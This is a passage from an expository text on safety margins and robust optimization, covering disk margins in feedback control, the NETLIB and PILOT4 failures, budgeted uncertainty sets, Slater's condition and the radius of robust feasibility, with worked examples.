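At x = 0 every margin is 1. The nth constraint allows x to move by 1/n, so the first allows 1, the second 1/2 and the hundredth 1/100. For any radius r > 0, every constraint with n larger than 1/r fails at x = r. Zero is therefore the only feasible point, and the plan cannot move at all despite a margin of 1 on every constraint.

Each of these constraints is continuous and has Lipschitz constant n, but these constants grow without limit, so no single L works for all of them. If a common L exists, the proof of the basic theorem works unchanged for infinitely many constraints, because it applies to each constraint separately and gives the same radius m/L each time.

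The margins also need a common positive lower bound. The constraints 1/n − x ≥ 0, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, all have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a positive margin at x = 0. But the margins shrink towards zero as n grows, so any increase in x from 0, however small, violates some of the constraints. The margins have no minimum, and their greatest lower bound is zero. The theorem's first premise excludes this case by requiring every margin to be at least some fixed m > 0.

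A common L is sufficient but not necessary, because constraints can be arbitrarily steep if their margins are large enough. The constraints n − n|x| ≥ 0 have the same unbounded slopes as before, but each one holds until |x| exceeds 1. The requirement is therefore that the normalized margins, each margin divided by its own Lipschitz constant, stay above some positive number.

Engineering problems often have infinite families of constraints, such as a limit on the stress at every point along a beam or on a reactor's temperature at every moment of a run. These are usually harmless. If the constraint varies continuously with both the plan and the position t along the beam, and t covers a closed interval such as 0 to 1, then positive margins everywhere guarantee some positive radius. The guarantee can fail if the interval is missing an endpoint. It fails for the constraint 1 − |x|/t ≥ 0, with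 0 < t ≤ 1, because the slopes grow without limit as t approaches 0. This is the earlier counterexample with 1/t in place of n.

The safe radius for a finite list of constraints cannot be zero, but each added constraint can shrink it. If the list of constraints g_n stops at n = 1,000, the safe radius is 1/1,000, while the minimum margin is still 1. The calculation covers only the constraints on the list.

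### Equality constraints

An equality h(x) = 0, written as two inequalities, has the margins h(x) and −h(x). These add up to zero at every x, so the smaller is never positive.

One solution is to eliminate a variable. Suppose the factory in the running example must make exactly two products in total, so x₁ + x₂ = 2. Substituting 2 − x₁ for x₂ in the material constraint gives 10 − 3x₁ − 4(2 − x₁) = 2 + x₁ ≥ 0, and the other constraints become x₁ ≥ 0 and 2 − x₁ ≥ 0. At x₁ = 1 the margins are 3, 1 and 1, and every Lipschitz constant is 1, so x₁ can change by up to 1 in either direction.

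This guarantee covers only disturbances that satisfy the equality. It makes sense if something keeps the total fixed, for example a worker who makes one fewer of the second product for each extra one of the first. It does not cover a disturbance that raises x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged.

Elimination can also bring back the square-root problem. If the equality is x₁² + x₂² = 1 and x₂ is positive, then x₂ = √(1 − x₁²), which steepens without limit as x₁ approaches 1. A small change in x₁ can then change x₂ by more than even a large margin. Near that point it is better to eliminate x₁ and let x₂ vary.

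The alternative is to allow a tolerance. If the total may be anywhere between 1.9 and 2.1, the plan (1, 1) has a margin of 0.1 on each side. The sum x₁ + x₂ has Lipschitz constant √2, so the plan can move by 0.1/√2, or about 0.07, in any direction and stay within the tolerance. The material limit was 0.6 away, so the tolerance is now the tighter limit. In general, a tolerance of ±t allows a minimum margin of at most t. The purpose of the equality must also permit the tolerance, so if exactly two products are required, writing ±0.1 does not make a total of 2.1 acceptable.

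### One change at a time

A simple way to test a plan is to vary one quantity while the others stay fixed, but each allowance found this way holds only if the other quantities don't change. With 10 units of material, the plan (1, 1) leaves room to increase the first product by 1 or the second by 0.75, but increasing both by those amounts would take 13 units.

In this example, both quantities can change safely if each uses half of its own allowance. The plan then becomes (1.5, 1.375), which needs exactly 10 units. With d quantities, each could use 1/d of its allowance. This works because the feasible set is convex, meaning that every plan on the straight line between two feasible plans is also feasible. If the set is not convex, there may be no fraction of the separate allowances that is safe to use together.

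Control engineers face this problem in feedback loops, which measure a system's output, compare it with a target and apply a correction, as a thermostat or an autopilot does. If the correction is too strong or too late, it adds to the next error instead of cancelling it, and the system can swing more and more widely. Someone adjusting a slow shower alternates between cold and scalding water for the same reason. The constraint is that the loop stays stable, so that such swings die away.

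Gain is the factor by which the loop multiplies a signal on each pass. Phase is the signal's shift in time, expressed as an angle. A full cycle is 360°, so a delay of 45° is an eighth of a cycle. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the gain can change, with the phase fixed, before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much the phase can change, with the gain fixed, before the loop becomes unstable.

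*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives an extreme example of a loop that looks robust when its gain and phase are changed separately. It tolerates a phase change of up to 45° alone, or a gain multiplied by any factor between 0.2 and 2.1 alone, but a small change in both at once can make it unstable. *Understanding Disk Margin* (Douglas, 2020) tests particular combinations on a different loop, which tolerates a 4.5-fold gain alone or a delay of about 37° alone. That loop becomes unstable with a gain of 1.3 and a delay of 30°. It also becomes unstable with a gain of 3 and a delay of 10°, although each of these two changes is well inside its own limit.

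Combined errors in gain and phase are normal in practice. Seiler and colleagues compare measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model that engineers might use to design a controller. At higher frequencies, the drives differ from the model in both gain and phase.

### The disk margin

A complex number f can represent a combined change in gain and phase. Its length is the gain factor, its angle is the phase change, and f = 1 means no change. A gain margin covers only points on a straight line through 1, and a phase margin covers only points on a circle through 1, so most of the plane is untested. The disk margin is the size of the largest disk containing 1 in which every value of f keeps the loop stable. Engineers choose beforehand how far to skew the disk towards higher or lower gain.

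One version has a short derivation. Let H be the complex number by which the loop multiplies a wave of a given frequency. A stable loop reaches the edge of instability when a change makes fH equal to −1 at some frequency. The wave then returns at full size but half a cycle late, and since the loop subtracts what comes back, it reinforces itself. Now write f = 1/(1 − δ), so that δ = 0 means no change. Then fH = −1 exactly when δ = 1 + H, and the smallest δ that can destabilize the loop has the size

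min |1 + H|,

where the minimum is over all frequencies. This is the distance between the loop's response and the point −1. Like the Chebyshev radius, it covers every direction at once.

In another example, Seiler and colleagues use a disk margin that treats increases and decreases in gain evenly. The loop tolerates a 3.6-fold gain alone or a phase change of 29.1° alone. The disk guarantees stability for separate changes in gain, by a factor between 0.63 and 1.59, or in phase, by up to 25.8°, and for every combination inside the disk. A combination on the disk's boundary, about 23% more gain with a delay of about 23°, destabilizes the loop. *Stability Analysis Using Disk Margins*, a guide from MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, shows the trade-off between gain and phase for the same loop. If the phase may vary by about 17° either way, the guaranteed gain factor falls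 from about 1.6 to about 1.4.

A disk leaves out some safe changes. For example, Douglas's loop is stable at three times its normal gain, but that change lies outside the disk. Douglas argues that this omission matters little, because at three times the gain even a small phase change would make the loop unstable.

### The spinning satellite

Margins can be misleading in the same way when a system has several feedback loops, even if only the gains change. MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* models a satellite that spins about one axis while two loops control its rotation about the other two. When engineers test either loop with the other unchanged, its gain margin is infinite and its phase margin is 90°. But if the gain falls by 10% in one loop and rises by 10% in the other, the system becomes unstable.

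The model is small enough to show why. Let f₁ and f₂ be the factors by which the two gains change. The system's natural motions grow or die away at rates s that solve

s² + (f₁ + f₂)s + f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 0,

and for positive gains they all die away exactly when

f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) > 0.

With no change in either gain, the left-hand side is 1. If only f₁ changes, f₂ is still 1, so the second term is zero and the left-hand side is f₁, which is positive for every positive gain. Each loop therefore appears to have an infinite margin. With f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 1.1, the first term is 0.99 and the second is −1, so the sum is −0.01 and the system is unstable. If both gains rise by 10% instead, the sum is 2.21, so stability depends on the direction of the joint change as much as on its size.

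The boundary is about 0.14 away, but the slope at the starting point, √2, would put it about 0.7 away. The slope is misleading because the 100 in the second term makes the expression curve sharply. The slope was also misleading for the curved constraint 4 − x² ≥ 0.

A disk margin calculated for both loops together reveals the weakness. It allows each gain to vary independently between 0.905 and 1.105 times its normal value, or each phase to vary by up to 5.7°. When Seiler and colleagues let the signals into and out of the satellite vary at the same time, the allowance for each gain fell to about 5%. Disk margins calculated for each loop separately do not reveal the weakness, because they are as good as the classical margins.

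Single-loop tests overstate robustness more for some controllers than for others. MathWorks' *diskmargin*, a manual page for the function that calculates these margins, uses the same satellite with a different controller. Each loop again has an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90°, so the single-loop results are the same for both controllers. But with this controller, the two gains can vary independently by a factor of up to 1.46.

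### When software optimizes the measured margins

Seiler and colleagues warn that automated design makes such hidden weaknesses more likely. Controllers that engineers designed mainly with graphs were usually too simple to combine large gain and phase margins with poor robustness to simultaneous changes in both. A computer that searches a much richer class of controllers may find designs that improve both margins while reducing that robustness. Their extreme loop shows that such designs exist, but not how often an optimizer would choose one. Douglas accepts that the classical margins and the disk margin seldom differ this much in real single loops, and considers the disk margin more valuable for systems with several loops.

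The natural remedy is to optimize a measure that includes changes that occur together. MathWorks' tuning software does this for gain and phase. An engineer can enter a separate target for each margin, and the software converts them into the smallest disk that meets both. If the targets are a gain factor of 2 and a phase change of 45°, the phase target requires the larger disk, and the design must withstand every combination of gain and phase changes inside it.

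## What does a margin cost, and what happens without one?

Software that optimizes profit, cost or weight without rewarding a margin usually returns a plan whose minimum margin is zero. Suppose each product in the running example earns one unit of profit, so the factory wants to maximize x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1) every margin is positive, so by the basic theorem a small enough step in any direction is feasible. Some of those steps raise the profit, so (1, 1) cannot be the best plan, and neither can any other plan with a positive minimum margin. The same argument shows that in any linear program whose objective, the quantity to be optimized, is not constant, a best solution, if one exists, has at least one margin equal to zero.

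The best plan here is (10/3, 0), which earns 3.33 and uses all 10 units of material. If the first product turns out to need 3.003 units of material instead of 3, an error of 0.1%, the plan needs 10.01 units and fails. If errors in either direction are equally likely, the plan fails half the time. Smaller errors reduce the size of the shortage but not how often it happens.

### Robust optimization

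In robust optimization, the analyst first chooses an uncertainty set, which contains the values that the data might take. A plan is acceptable only if it meets every constraint for every member of that set, and the software looks for the best acceptable plan. According to the textbook *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, this approach assumes that the planner has to fix the plan before learning the true data, cannot tolerate any violation while the data are inside the set, and takes no responsibility for what happens if they fall outside it.

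For a linear constraint, the test amounts to a computed back-off. Suppose the factory knows the material requirements, 3 and 4, only to within 10%. The true figures could be anything from 2.7 to 3.3 and from 3.6 to 4.4, which gives infinitely many versions of the constraint. But the factory cannot make a negative amount of anything, so the worst version is always the one with both figures at their highest. The constraint becomes 10 − 3.3x₁ − 4.4x₂ ≥ 0, or

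10 − 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≥ 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂.

The right-hand side is the back-off. At (1, 1) it is 0.7 units, well within the margin of 3. In general, if the jth coefficient can be off by up to dⱼ, the back-off is d₁|x₁| + d₂|x₂| + … .

This back-off depends on the plan, unlike the fixed amount b in the constraint g(x) ≥ b. A plan that multiplies uncertain coefficients by large quantities needs a larger back-off, so the software can reduce the back-off by choosing a plan that multiplies them by smaller quantities.

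With 10% uncertainty, the best plan makes 10/3.3, or about 3.03, units of the first product, and the profit is 9% lower than before. This loss is the price of robustness, which *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines as the performance that a robust design loses in the nominal scenario, where all the data take their expected values.

### PILOT4 and the NETLIB problems

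To find out how badly unprotected solutions fail in real problems, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a collection of test problems, in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*. Their survey *Robust optimization* (2002) explains that they treated a coefficient as exact if it belonged to an equality constraint or was a simple fraction with a denominator of at most 100. They treated the rest, such as −8.598819, as uncertain estimates. They then changed the estimates at random by up to 0.01% and checked the nominal solution, which the solver CPLEX had found for the original data.

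In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side, the constant that the rest of the constraint must reach or stay below. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that the violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in the problem PILOT4.

Constraint 372 of PILOT4 shows how a 0.1% error can badly violate a constraint that has no margin. It requires a weighted sum of quantities to be at least 23.387405. At the nominal solution, one term adds about 104,958 and the others subtract about 104,935, which leaves almost exactly the required minimum. The large positive term has a coefficient of 1, which is probably exact. If all the other coefficients are off by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the subtracted terms grow by about 105, and the sum falls short by 450% of the required minimum.

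The 2002 survey attributes this 450% violation to errors of 0.01%, while the textbook attributes it to errors of 0.1%. The survey's figure is a misprint, because with the coefficients and solution values printed in the textbook, a change of 0.01% in 104,935 is only 10.5, or 45% of the right-hand side. The 210,000% violation, which did occur with errors of 0.01%, must therefore come from another constraint in PILOT4.

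Errors can cause large violations even when they aren't the worst case. In 1,000 samples with independent random errors of up to 0.1%, constraint 372 failed about half the time, as expected with no margin. In 18% of the samples, it failed by more than 150% of the right-hand side. The textbook also gives a mean violation of 125%, but this fits the printed coefficients only if the average covers just the samples in which the constraint failed.

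These percentages look worse because the right-hand side is so small compared with the terms on the left. A shortfall of 105 is only 0.1% of the quantities involved, and whether it matters depends on what the constraint represents. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also inferred the uncertainty from how the numbers looked rather than measuring it. Still, an accuracy of three or four digits is a modest assumption for technological data, and a solution that needs much more accuracy is hard to trust.

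Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed robust solutions for the problems whose nominal solutions had failed. Protection against errors of 0.1%, ten times as large as the errors that had revealed the failures, never worsened the objective by more than 1%. Each problem must therefore have had another plan that was almost as good and far less sensitive. The solver did not select it because even a tiny advantage in the objective makes the sensitive plan optimal.

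### An antenna that works only on paper

The same survey describes the design of an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring, and the antenna's response in any direction is the weighted sum of the rings' responses. At angles of 77° to 90° from the plane of the rings, the response has to be between 0.9 and 1. From 0° to 70°, it should be as close to zero as possible. The sidelobe level is the largest magnitude of the response in that range.

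The optimal design has a sidelobe level of 0.018, but no amplifier reproduces a weight exactly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas for each size of error, with a random error in every weight. They compared this nominal design with two robust ones. The interval design is built to withstand all the errors taking their worst values together, while the ellipsoidal design uses a smaller uncertainty set that leaves out such extreme combinations.

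| Design | Sidelobe level, no errors | With errors up to 0.1% | With errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Interval | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

With errors of 0.1%, the nominal antenna is useless. The two robust designs, which were designed to allow for errors of 0.1%, hardly change even with errors of 2%. At that level, the ellipsoidal design strayed outside the band from 0.9 to 1 by at most 0.009, and the interval design stayed inside it in every sample.

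The nominal design fails for the same reason as PILOT4. No ring has a response larger than π, so errors of 0.1% can produce a sidelobe level of 536 only if the absolute values of the weights add up to at least 536/(0.001π), or about 170,000. The design relies on these weights cancelling almost perfectly to leave a response of about 1.

The ellipsoidal design's calculated sidelobe level is 3.6 times that of the nominal design, a far larger increase than in the NETLIB study. But nobody could build an antenna that achieves the nominal level of 0.018 from parts with errors of 0.1%, so the designer gives up only a theoretical advantage. The choice between the two robust designs is more realistic, and the smaller uncertainty set lowers the sidelobe level by about 40%.

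Protection reduced performance much less in another of the survey's examples, a truss of thin bars fixed at one end. The nominal truss is as stiff as possible under one main load. A different load only 1% as large can make its compliance, a measure of how far it gives way, 17 times what it is under the main load. The robust truss is designed to also withstand stray loads of up to 10% of the main one. Its compliance under the main load is only 0.24% higher than the nominal truss's, and it barely rises under any of the stray loads.

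### How many coefficients can go wrong at once?

Allen Soyster published the interval approach in 1973. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call his version "extremely conservative" because it assumes that every coefficient in every constraint takes its worst value at the same time. If the errors are independent, that is very unlikely in a constraint with hundreds of terms, where many of the errors will cancel.

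Their alternative is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball of possible errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the back-off for one constraint is then

Ω√(d₁²x₁² + d₂²x₂² + …),

where the safety parameter Ω determines how rare an error has to be before the analyst ignores it. If n terms can each be off by up to d, the interval back-off is nd and the ellipsoidal one is Ωd√n. An Ω of 5.24 limits the chance of a violation to about one in a million when the errors are independent and average zero. With 10,000 terms, the ellipsoidal back-off is then 524d instead of 10,000d. With 10 terms, however, it is 16.6d, which is more than the full worst case of 10d. An ellipsoid on its own therefore saves nothing in short constraints.

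The square root also turns a linear program into a harder type of problem. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, kept the robust problem a linear program by using a budget of uncertainty, Γ. In its simplest form, an analyst assumes that at most Γ of the coefficients in a constraint take their worst values while the rest keep their expected ones. The back-off is the sum of the Γ largest terms dⱼ|xⱼ|. At (1, 1) in the running example, it is 0.4 for Γ = 1 and 0.7 for Γ = 2. A budget of zero gives the nominal problem, and a budget of n gives Soyster's. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, note that for problems with yes-or-no decisions and uncertain costs, the version with a budget can be solved in polynomial time if the original can.

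In practice all the coefficients may be slightly wrong, not just Γ of them. The budget still gives useful protection if the errors are independent and symmetric around zero. In that case the chance of violating the constraint is at most

e^(−Γ²/2n).

To see why, let cⱼ = dⱼ|xⱼ| be the most that the jth error can use up, and let cⱼηⱼ be what it actually uses, with ηⱼ between −1 and 1. The constraint can fail only if the sum of all the cⱼηⱼ exceeds the back-off. For this to happen, the terms outside the Γ largest have to use more than the Γ largest leave unused:

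sum of cⱼ(1 − ηⱼ) over the Γ largest terms < sum of cⱼηⱼ over the others.

Let c be the smallest of the Γ largest cⱼ. If c is zero, the terms outside the budget are all zero and the constraint cannot fail. Otherwise, replacing each cⱼ on the left by c can only make the left-hand side smaller, so the inequality still holds. Dividing by c and rearranging gives

Γ < sum of ηⱼ over the Γ largest terms + sum of (cⱼ/c)ηⱼ over the others.

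The right-hand side is now a sum of n independent random terms, each with mean zero and absolute value at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sum exceeds Γ with probability at most e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

The budget therefore has to grow only in proportion to √n. A Γ of about 3√n is enough to keep the chance of a violation below 1%, which is 30 out of 100 coefficients or 303 out of 10,000. With five coefficients, the formula gives a Γ above five, so a short constraint again needs protection against the full worst case.

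Bertsimas and Sim illustrate the trade-off with a knapsack problem, in which the planner chooses the most valuable selection from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight can be off by 10%. Full protection reduces the value of the selection by 5.5%. A budget of about 37 reduces it by 1.54%, and a sharper version of the probability bound shows that the chance of exceeding the weight limit is then at most 0.57%. The simple bound above gives 3.4% for the same budget.

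All these savings depend on errors cancelling. If the items are heavier because they all got wet, their errors have the same sign, the probability bound doesn't apply, and Soyster's worst case is quite realistic.

### When is a margin expensive?

A small back-off costs about as much profit as the same amount of extra resource would add. Economists call this value the constraint's shadow price. In the running example, another unit of material would let the factory make another third of a product, so holding back one unit costs a third of a unit of profit, or 10%. If the factory had a second material that it never used up, holding some back would cost nothing until the back-off exceeded the unused amount.

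In a linear program, each further unit of a fixed back-off worsens the best achievable result by at least as much as the one before, because the best plan loses the least valuable uses first. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026), a study of electricity purchasing under uncertain market prices, shows a similar pattern. Moderate protection reduced sensitivity to prices without adding much to the initial cost, while more conservative capacity investments added more.

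The NETLIB result concerns errors of 0.1%, so it is not evidence that margins reduce the objective only slightly in general. In the running example, protecting against errors of 0.1% costs 0.1% of the profit, but protecting against errors of 10% costs 9%, because the factory has no plan that avoids the uncertain material requirements.

Protection requires a smaller sacrifice when good alternatives exist. Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, plan the delivery of relief supplies after a typhoon, when some roads may be impassable. Their method finds the roads that carry the most supplies and penalizes them in the model, so that the next plan spreads the deliveries over more routes. This adds little to the journey if another road is nearly as short, but a lot if the only alternative is a long detour.

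Having to commit early can also leave a planner without a robust plan. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a small example with two uncertain coefficients that always add up to 2. Every possible pair of values has a feasible plan with the same objective value, so a planner who could wait for the data would lose nothing to the uncertainty. But no single plan is feasible for all the pairs, so no robust plan exists if the planner has to decide beforehand.

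The price of robustness also leaves out what a violation would have cost. In a power-supply example from *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026), when less energy arrives than planned, the planner has to adjust the plan and buy power to fill the gap. After these adjustments, the robust plans were more than 1.1% cheaper than the nominal plan. Large violations still occurred, however. The average of the largest violation in each run fell only from 42.3% to just under 40.5% with the smallest uncertainty sets, and somewhat further with larger ones.

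### Fitting the uncertainty set to the problem

A planner who accepts a 5% chance of failure does not want to give up value to bring that chance close to zero. *Decision-Weighted Limit Theorems* (Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues, 2026) finds that an established type of uncertainty set makes planners do this. This set limits the total error in all the coefficients, including those of items that the plan leaves out. In a knapsack problem, the worst case can therefore make every packed item heavier and offset the error by making the unpacked items lighter, although their weights don't affect the plan.

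Their alternative uses only the total weight of the packed items. If the errors are independent, this total approximately follows a normal distribution, so a back-off of 1.645 standard deviations gives a failure rate of about 5%. In 16,000 knapsack problems, this raised the value of the packed items by an average of 20.9% compared with the older sets. The average failure rate was between 3.45% and 4.95%, depending on the distribution of the errors, and close to zero with the older sets. The 5% is approximate because the normal distribution fits well when many items contribute to the uncertainty but can fit badly when one item contributes most of it.

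A more basic difficulty with budgets is choosing the ranges and Γ. Fairbrother and colleagues write that, after more than 20 years of research, it was still largely unknown how to do this systematically from data. Their method fits a budgeted set to recorded cost scenarios, such as travel times on different days. They then calculate a limit on the resulting plan's worst-case cost over those scenarios. In one illustration, the limit is 1.56 times the lowest achievable worst-case cost. Plans usually did much better than their limits. In 500 randomly generated data sets they were close to optimal, and many were exactly optimal even though the guarantee allowed a higher cost. The method also worked on travel times for 1,318 road segments in Chicago. But the guarantee covers only the recorded scenarios, so it does not apply to a day with worse traffic than any on record.

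In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) aim for sets that contain the next outcome with a chosen probability. They use conformal prediction, which in its simplest form ranks past forecast errors by size. With 99 past errors, a set that extends to the 90th smallest has at least a 90% chance of containing the next error, provided it comes from the same conditions as the past ones.

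This method sets the size of the set but not its shape, so Chen and colleagues used software to find the shape with the lowest worst-case cost. A smaller set did not always lower that cost, because it could still extend in a direction where errors raise the cost. When the software used the same data to choose both shape and size, the set fitted those errors too closely, and its coverage could fall below 90%. Setting the size with a separate batch of data restored the guarantee with little increase in cost.

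## If the requirements themselves change, does any acceptable option remain?

A planner who chooses a robust plan gives up some profit so that the plan still meets the requirements after any change in an uncertainty set. If the set is too large, no plan can do this. How far the requirements can change before no acceptable plan remains depends partly on whether the planner has to choose before or after seeing the change.

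### Adjusting afterwards or committing beforehand

Suppose a bakery has to bake at least as many loaves as its customers want, and may throw away at most 50. If demand is d and the bakery bakes x loaves, the constraints are

x − d ≥ 0 and d + 50 − x ≥ 0.

Demand, d, is between 100 and 200 loaves. If the bakery knows the day's demand before it starts, it can bake d + 25 loaves, which leaves a margin of 25 above the minimum of d and 25 below the maximum of d + 50. If it has to commit the night before, it needs to bake at least 200 loaves in case the day is busy and at most 150 in case it is quiet, which is impossible. So no single plan works for every level of demand, even though each level has a plan with a positive margin.

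*Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2006) calls a decision "here and now" if the planner must fix it before seeing the data, and "wait and see" if it can depend on data that have already arrived. Many problems contain both kinds. In a warehouse, for example, this month's order can depend on last month's demand but not on next month's. A plan for such a problem includes rules, such as the bakery's d + 25, as well as numbers.

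In *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004) extended robust optimization to such plans. A rule can be any function of the data, and there are too many functions to search. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example that is an ordinary linear program if every variable is fixed beforehand, but NP-hard if some can adjust, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. They therefore allow only rules that add a constant to fixed multiples of the observed data, as the bakery's rule does. This restriction can exclude some workable plans, but it allows every fixed plan and keeps the calculation manageable for many linear problems.

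Waiting helps the bakery because the same number d appears in both constraints, so demand cannot be high in one and low in the other. Suppose the upper limit came instead from freezer space, which varies between 150 and 250 loaves independently of demand. Demand could then be 200 loaves when the freezer has space for only 150, and even a baker who knew both numbers would have no feasible plan.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, prove a general version of this. Suppose that each constraint has its own data, which enter it linearly and vary over a convex set, and that the plans come from a closed, bounded and convex set on which the constraints are concave functions. Then one plan satisfies all versions of the constraints exactly when each version has a plan that satisfies it. If no single plan works, some finite list of versions is already impossible to satisfy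 together, because the set of plans is closed and bounded. Concavity then gives a weighted sum of the constraints on this list that is negative at every plan. Averaging the versions of each constraint with the same weights gives another possible version of it, and these averages can all occur at once because each constraint has its own data. They have the same negative weighted sum, so no plan satisfies them all, even if the planner waits to see the requirements before choosing.

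In *When are static and adjustable robust optimization problems with constraint-wise uncertainty equivalent?*, Marandi and den Hertog (2017) give conditions under which adjusting doesn't improve the worst-case result either, again with separate data for each constraint.

### Slater's condition

A system of constraints satisfies Slater's condition if some plan meets every constraint strictly. For a finite list of constraints, this means that some plan has a positive minimum margin. If such a plan exists, the system stays solvable under small changes in its data, even if nobody uses that plan.

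The proof applies the basic theorem to the data, as for the factory's fixed plan (1, 1). Let m be the minimum margin of the strictly feasible plan x̂. As a function of the numbers c and s, the margin s − c·x̂ of a linear constraint has Lipschitz constant √(‖x̂‖² + 1), so the plan survives every change of straight-line length α with

α ≤ m/√(‖x̂‖² + 1).

*Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs* uses the same argument with continuity in place of the explicit formula.

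A plan can remain feasible when the data change, even if any change to the plan itself would violate a constraint. One example is x = 0 under the infinitely many constraints 1 − n|x| ≥ 0. Each of these is equivalent to two linear constraints, 1 − nx ≥ 0 and 1 + nx ≥ 0, and at x = 0 an error in the coefficient n has no effect. The plan therefore remains feasible under any errors that lower the constant 1 by no more than 1. With infinitely many constraints, this argument requires the margins at x̂ to have a common positive lower bound.

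If Slater's condition fails, meaning no plan satisfies every constraint with a positive margin, then tightening every constraint by any ε > 0, however small, leaves no feasible plan. For instance, x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 allow only x = 0, and changing the first to x ≥ 0.001 makes the pair impossible to satisfy. This assumes the two constraints can change separately. If they came from an equality x = c, where only c is uncertain, they would shift together, and changing c from 0 to 0.001 would make x = 0.001 the new plan.

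When the constraints are concave functions of the plan, so that the feasible set is convex, Slater's condition also limits how far a planner has to move. If a change in the data lowers every margin by at most e, where e is no larger than m, then moving any previously feasible plan a fraction e/m of the way towards x̂ gives a plan that is feasible after the change. By concavity, every margin at the new plan was at least (e/m)m = e before the change, so it is at least zero afterwards. In the factory example, the most profitable plan (10/3, 0) has a minimum margin of zero, while (1, 1) has a minimum margin of 1. If the stock of material falls by 0.1, moving a tenth of the way towards (1, 1) gives (3.1, 0.1), which needs 9.7 of the remaining 9.9 units.

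Without Slater's condition, a small disturbance can make the best plan jump even if the problem stays solvable. *Robust Convex Optimization* gives an example that minimizes x subject to x + 1 ≥ 0 and 0·x ≥ 0. The second constraint always holds, but with zero margin, and the best plan is x = −1. If the coefficient 0 could instead be p or −p, a robust plan must satisfy both px ≥ 0 and −px ≥ 0. For any nonzero p, however small, this forces x to be 0, so the best value jumps from −1 to 0. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that if the constraints are linear in the plan and the feasible set is bounded and satisfies Slater's condition, the loss in the best value shrinks at least in proportion to the size of the disturbance.

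### The radius of robust feasibility

Slater's condition guarantees some tolerance for errors in the data, and the radius of robust feasibility measures how much. The uncertainty set has a chosen shape U, such as a box or a ball, scaled by a factor α. The radius is the largest α for which at least one plan meets every version of the constraints in αU, or the limit of such α if there is no largest.

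Goberna, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2021), in *The radius of robust feasibility of uncertain mathematical programs*, illustrate it with the constraints x ≥ 0 and 2 − x ≥ 0. Every number in them is uncertain by up to α, including the constant 0 in the first. The worst versions are

(1 − α)x − α ≥ 0 and (2 − α) − (1 + α)x ≥ 0,

so a robust plan has to satisfy

α/(1 − α) ≤ x ≤ (2 − α)/(1 + α).

With α = 0.1, x can be anywhere from about 0.11 to 1.73. The interval narrows as α grows, and its ends meet when α(1 + α) = (2 − α)(1 − α), which simplifies to 4α = 2. At α = 1/2 the only plan left is x = 1, and no plan works for larger α, so the radius is 1/2.

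Planners would seldom want the greatest possible protection. Goberna and colleagues let the cost of a plan be x², so the lowest-cost robust plan is the lower end of the interval. At α = 1/3, which is two-thirds of the radius, that plan is x = 0.5 and its cost is 0.25. At the radius itself, the cost is 1.

Now suppose that the errors in each constraint, taken as a pair, have a straight-line length of at most α. A plan x then loses at most α√(x² + 1) of each margin, so it tolerates an α of up to

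min(x, 2 − x)/√(x² + 1).

The first ratio, x/√(x² + 1), increases with x, and the second decreases as x goes from 0 to 2, so the best plan is x = 1, where the ratios are equal. The radius there is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Goberna and colleagues obtain the radius as the distance from the origin to a region built from the constraints. Each constraint, written as s − c·x ≥ 0, gives a point (c, s), so x ≥ 0 gives (−1, 0) and 2 − x ≥ 0 gives (1, 2). The region is the segment joining these two points, together with everything directly above it. The segment lies on the line s = c + 1, whose nearest point to the origin is (−1/2, 1/2), so the distance is again 1/√2.

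The formula works because each point on the segment is a weighted average of the two constraints, and any plan that meets both must meet the average. A point directly below the origin represents the constraint s ≥ 0 for some negative s, which no plan can meet. So if errors move the segment below the origin, the constraints contradict each other. With more constraints, the segment becomes the smallest convex set containing all the points. Finding the distance is then a quadratic program, and the corresponding calculation for a box is a linear program, so standard software can solve both.

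The two radii, 0.5 and 0.71, differ only because they measure the same errors differently. At x = 1 each margin is 1, and an error of 1/2 in both of a constraint's numbers can reduce that margin to zero. The larger component of that error is 1/2, and its straight-line length is √(1/4 + 1/4) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

A plan can still succeed when the radius is exceeded. *Radius of Robust Feasibility Formulas for Classes of Convex Programs* (Goberna, Jeyakumar and colleagues, 2015) states that beyond the radius the probability of violating at least one constraint of the robust problem is 1. This is true in the sense that every plan violates some possible version of the constraints, but only one version will occur. If α is 0.6 in the box example, and the four errors are independent and uniformly distributed over their ranges, the plan x = 1 fails less than 3% of the time.

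### What the radius leaves out

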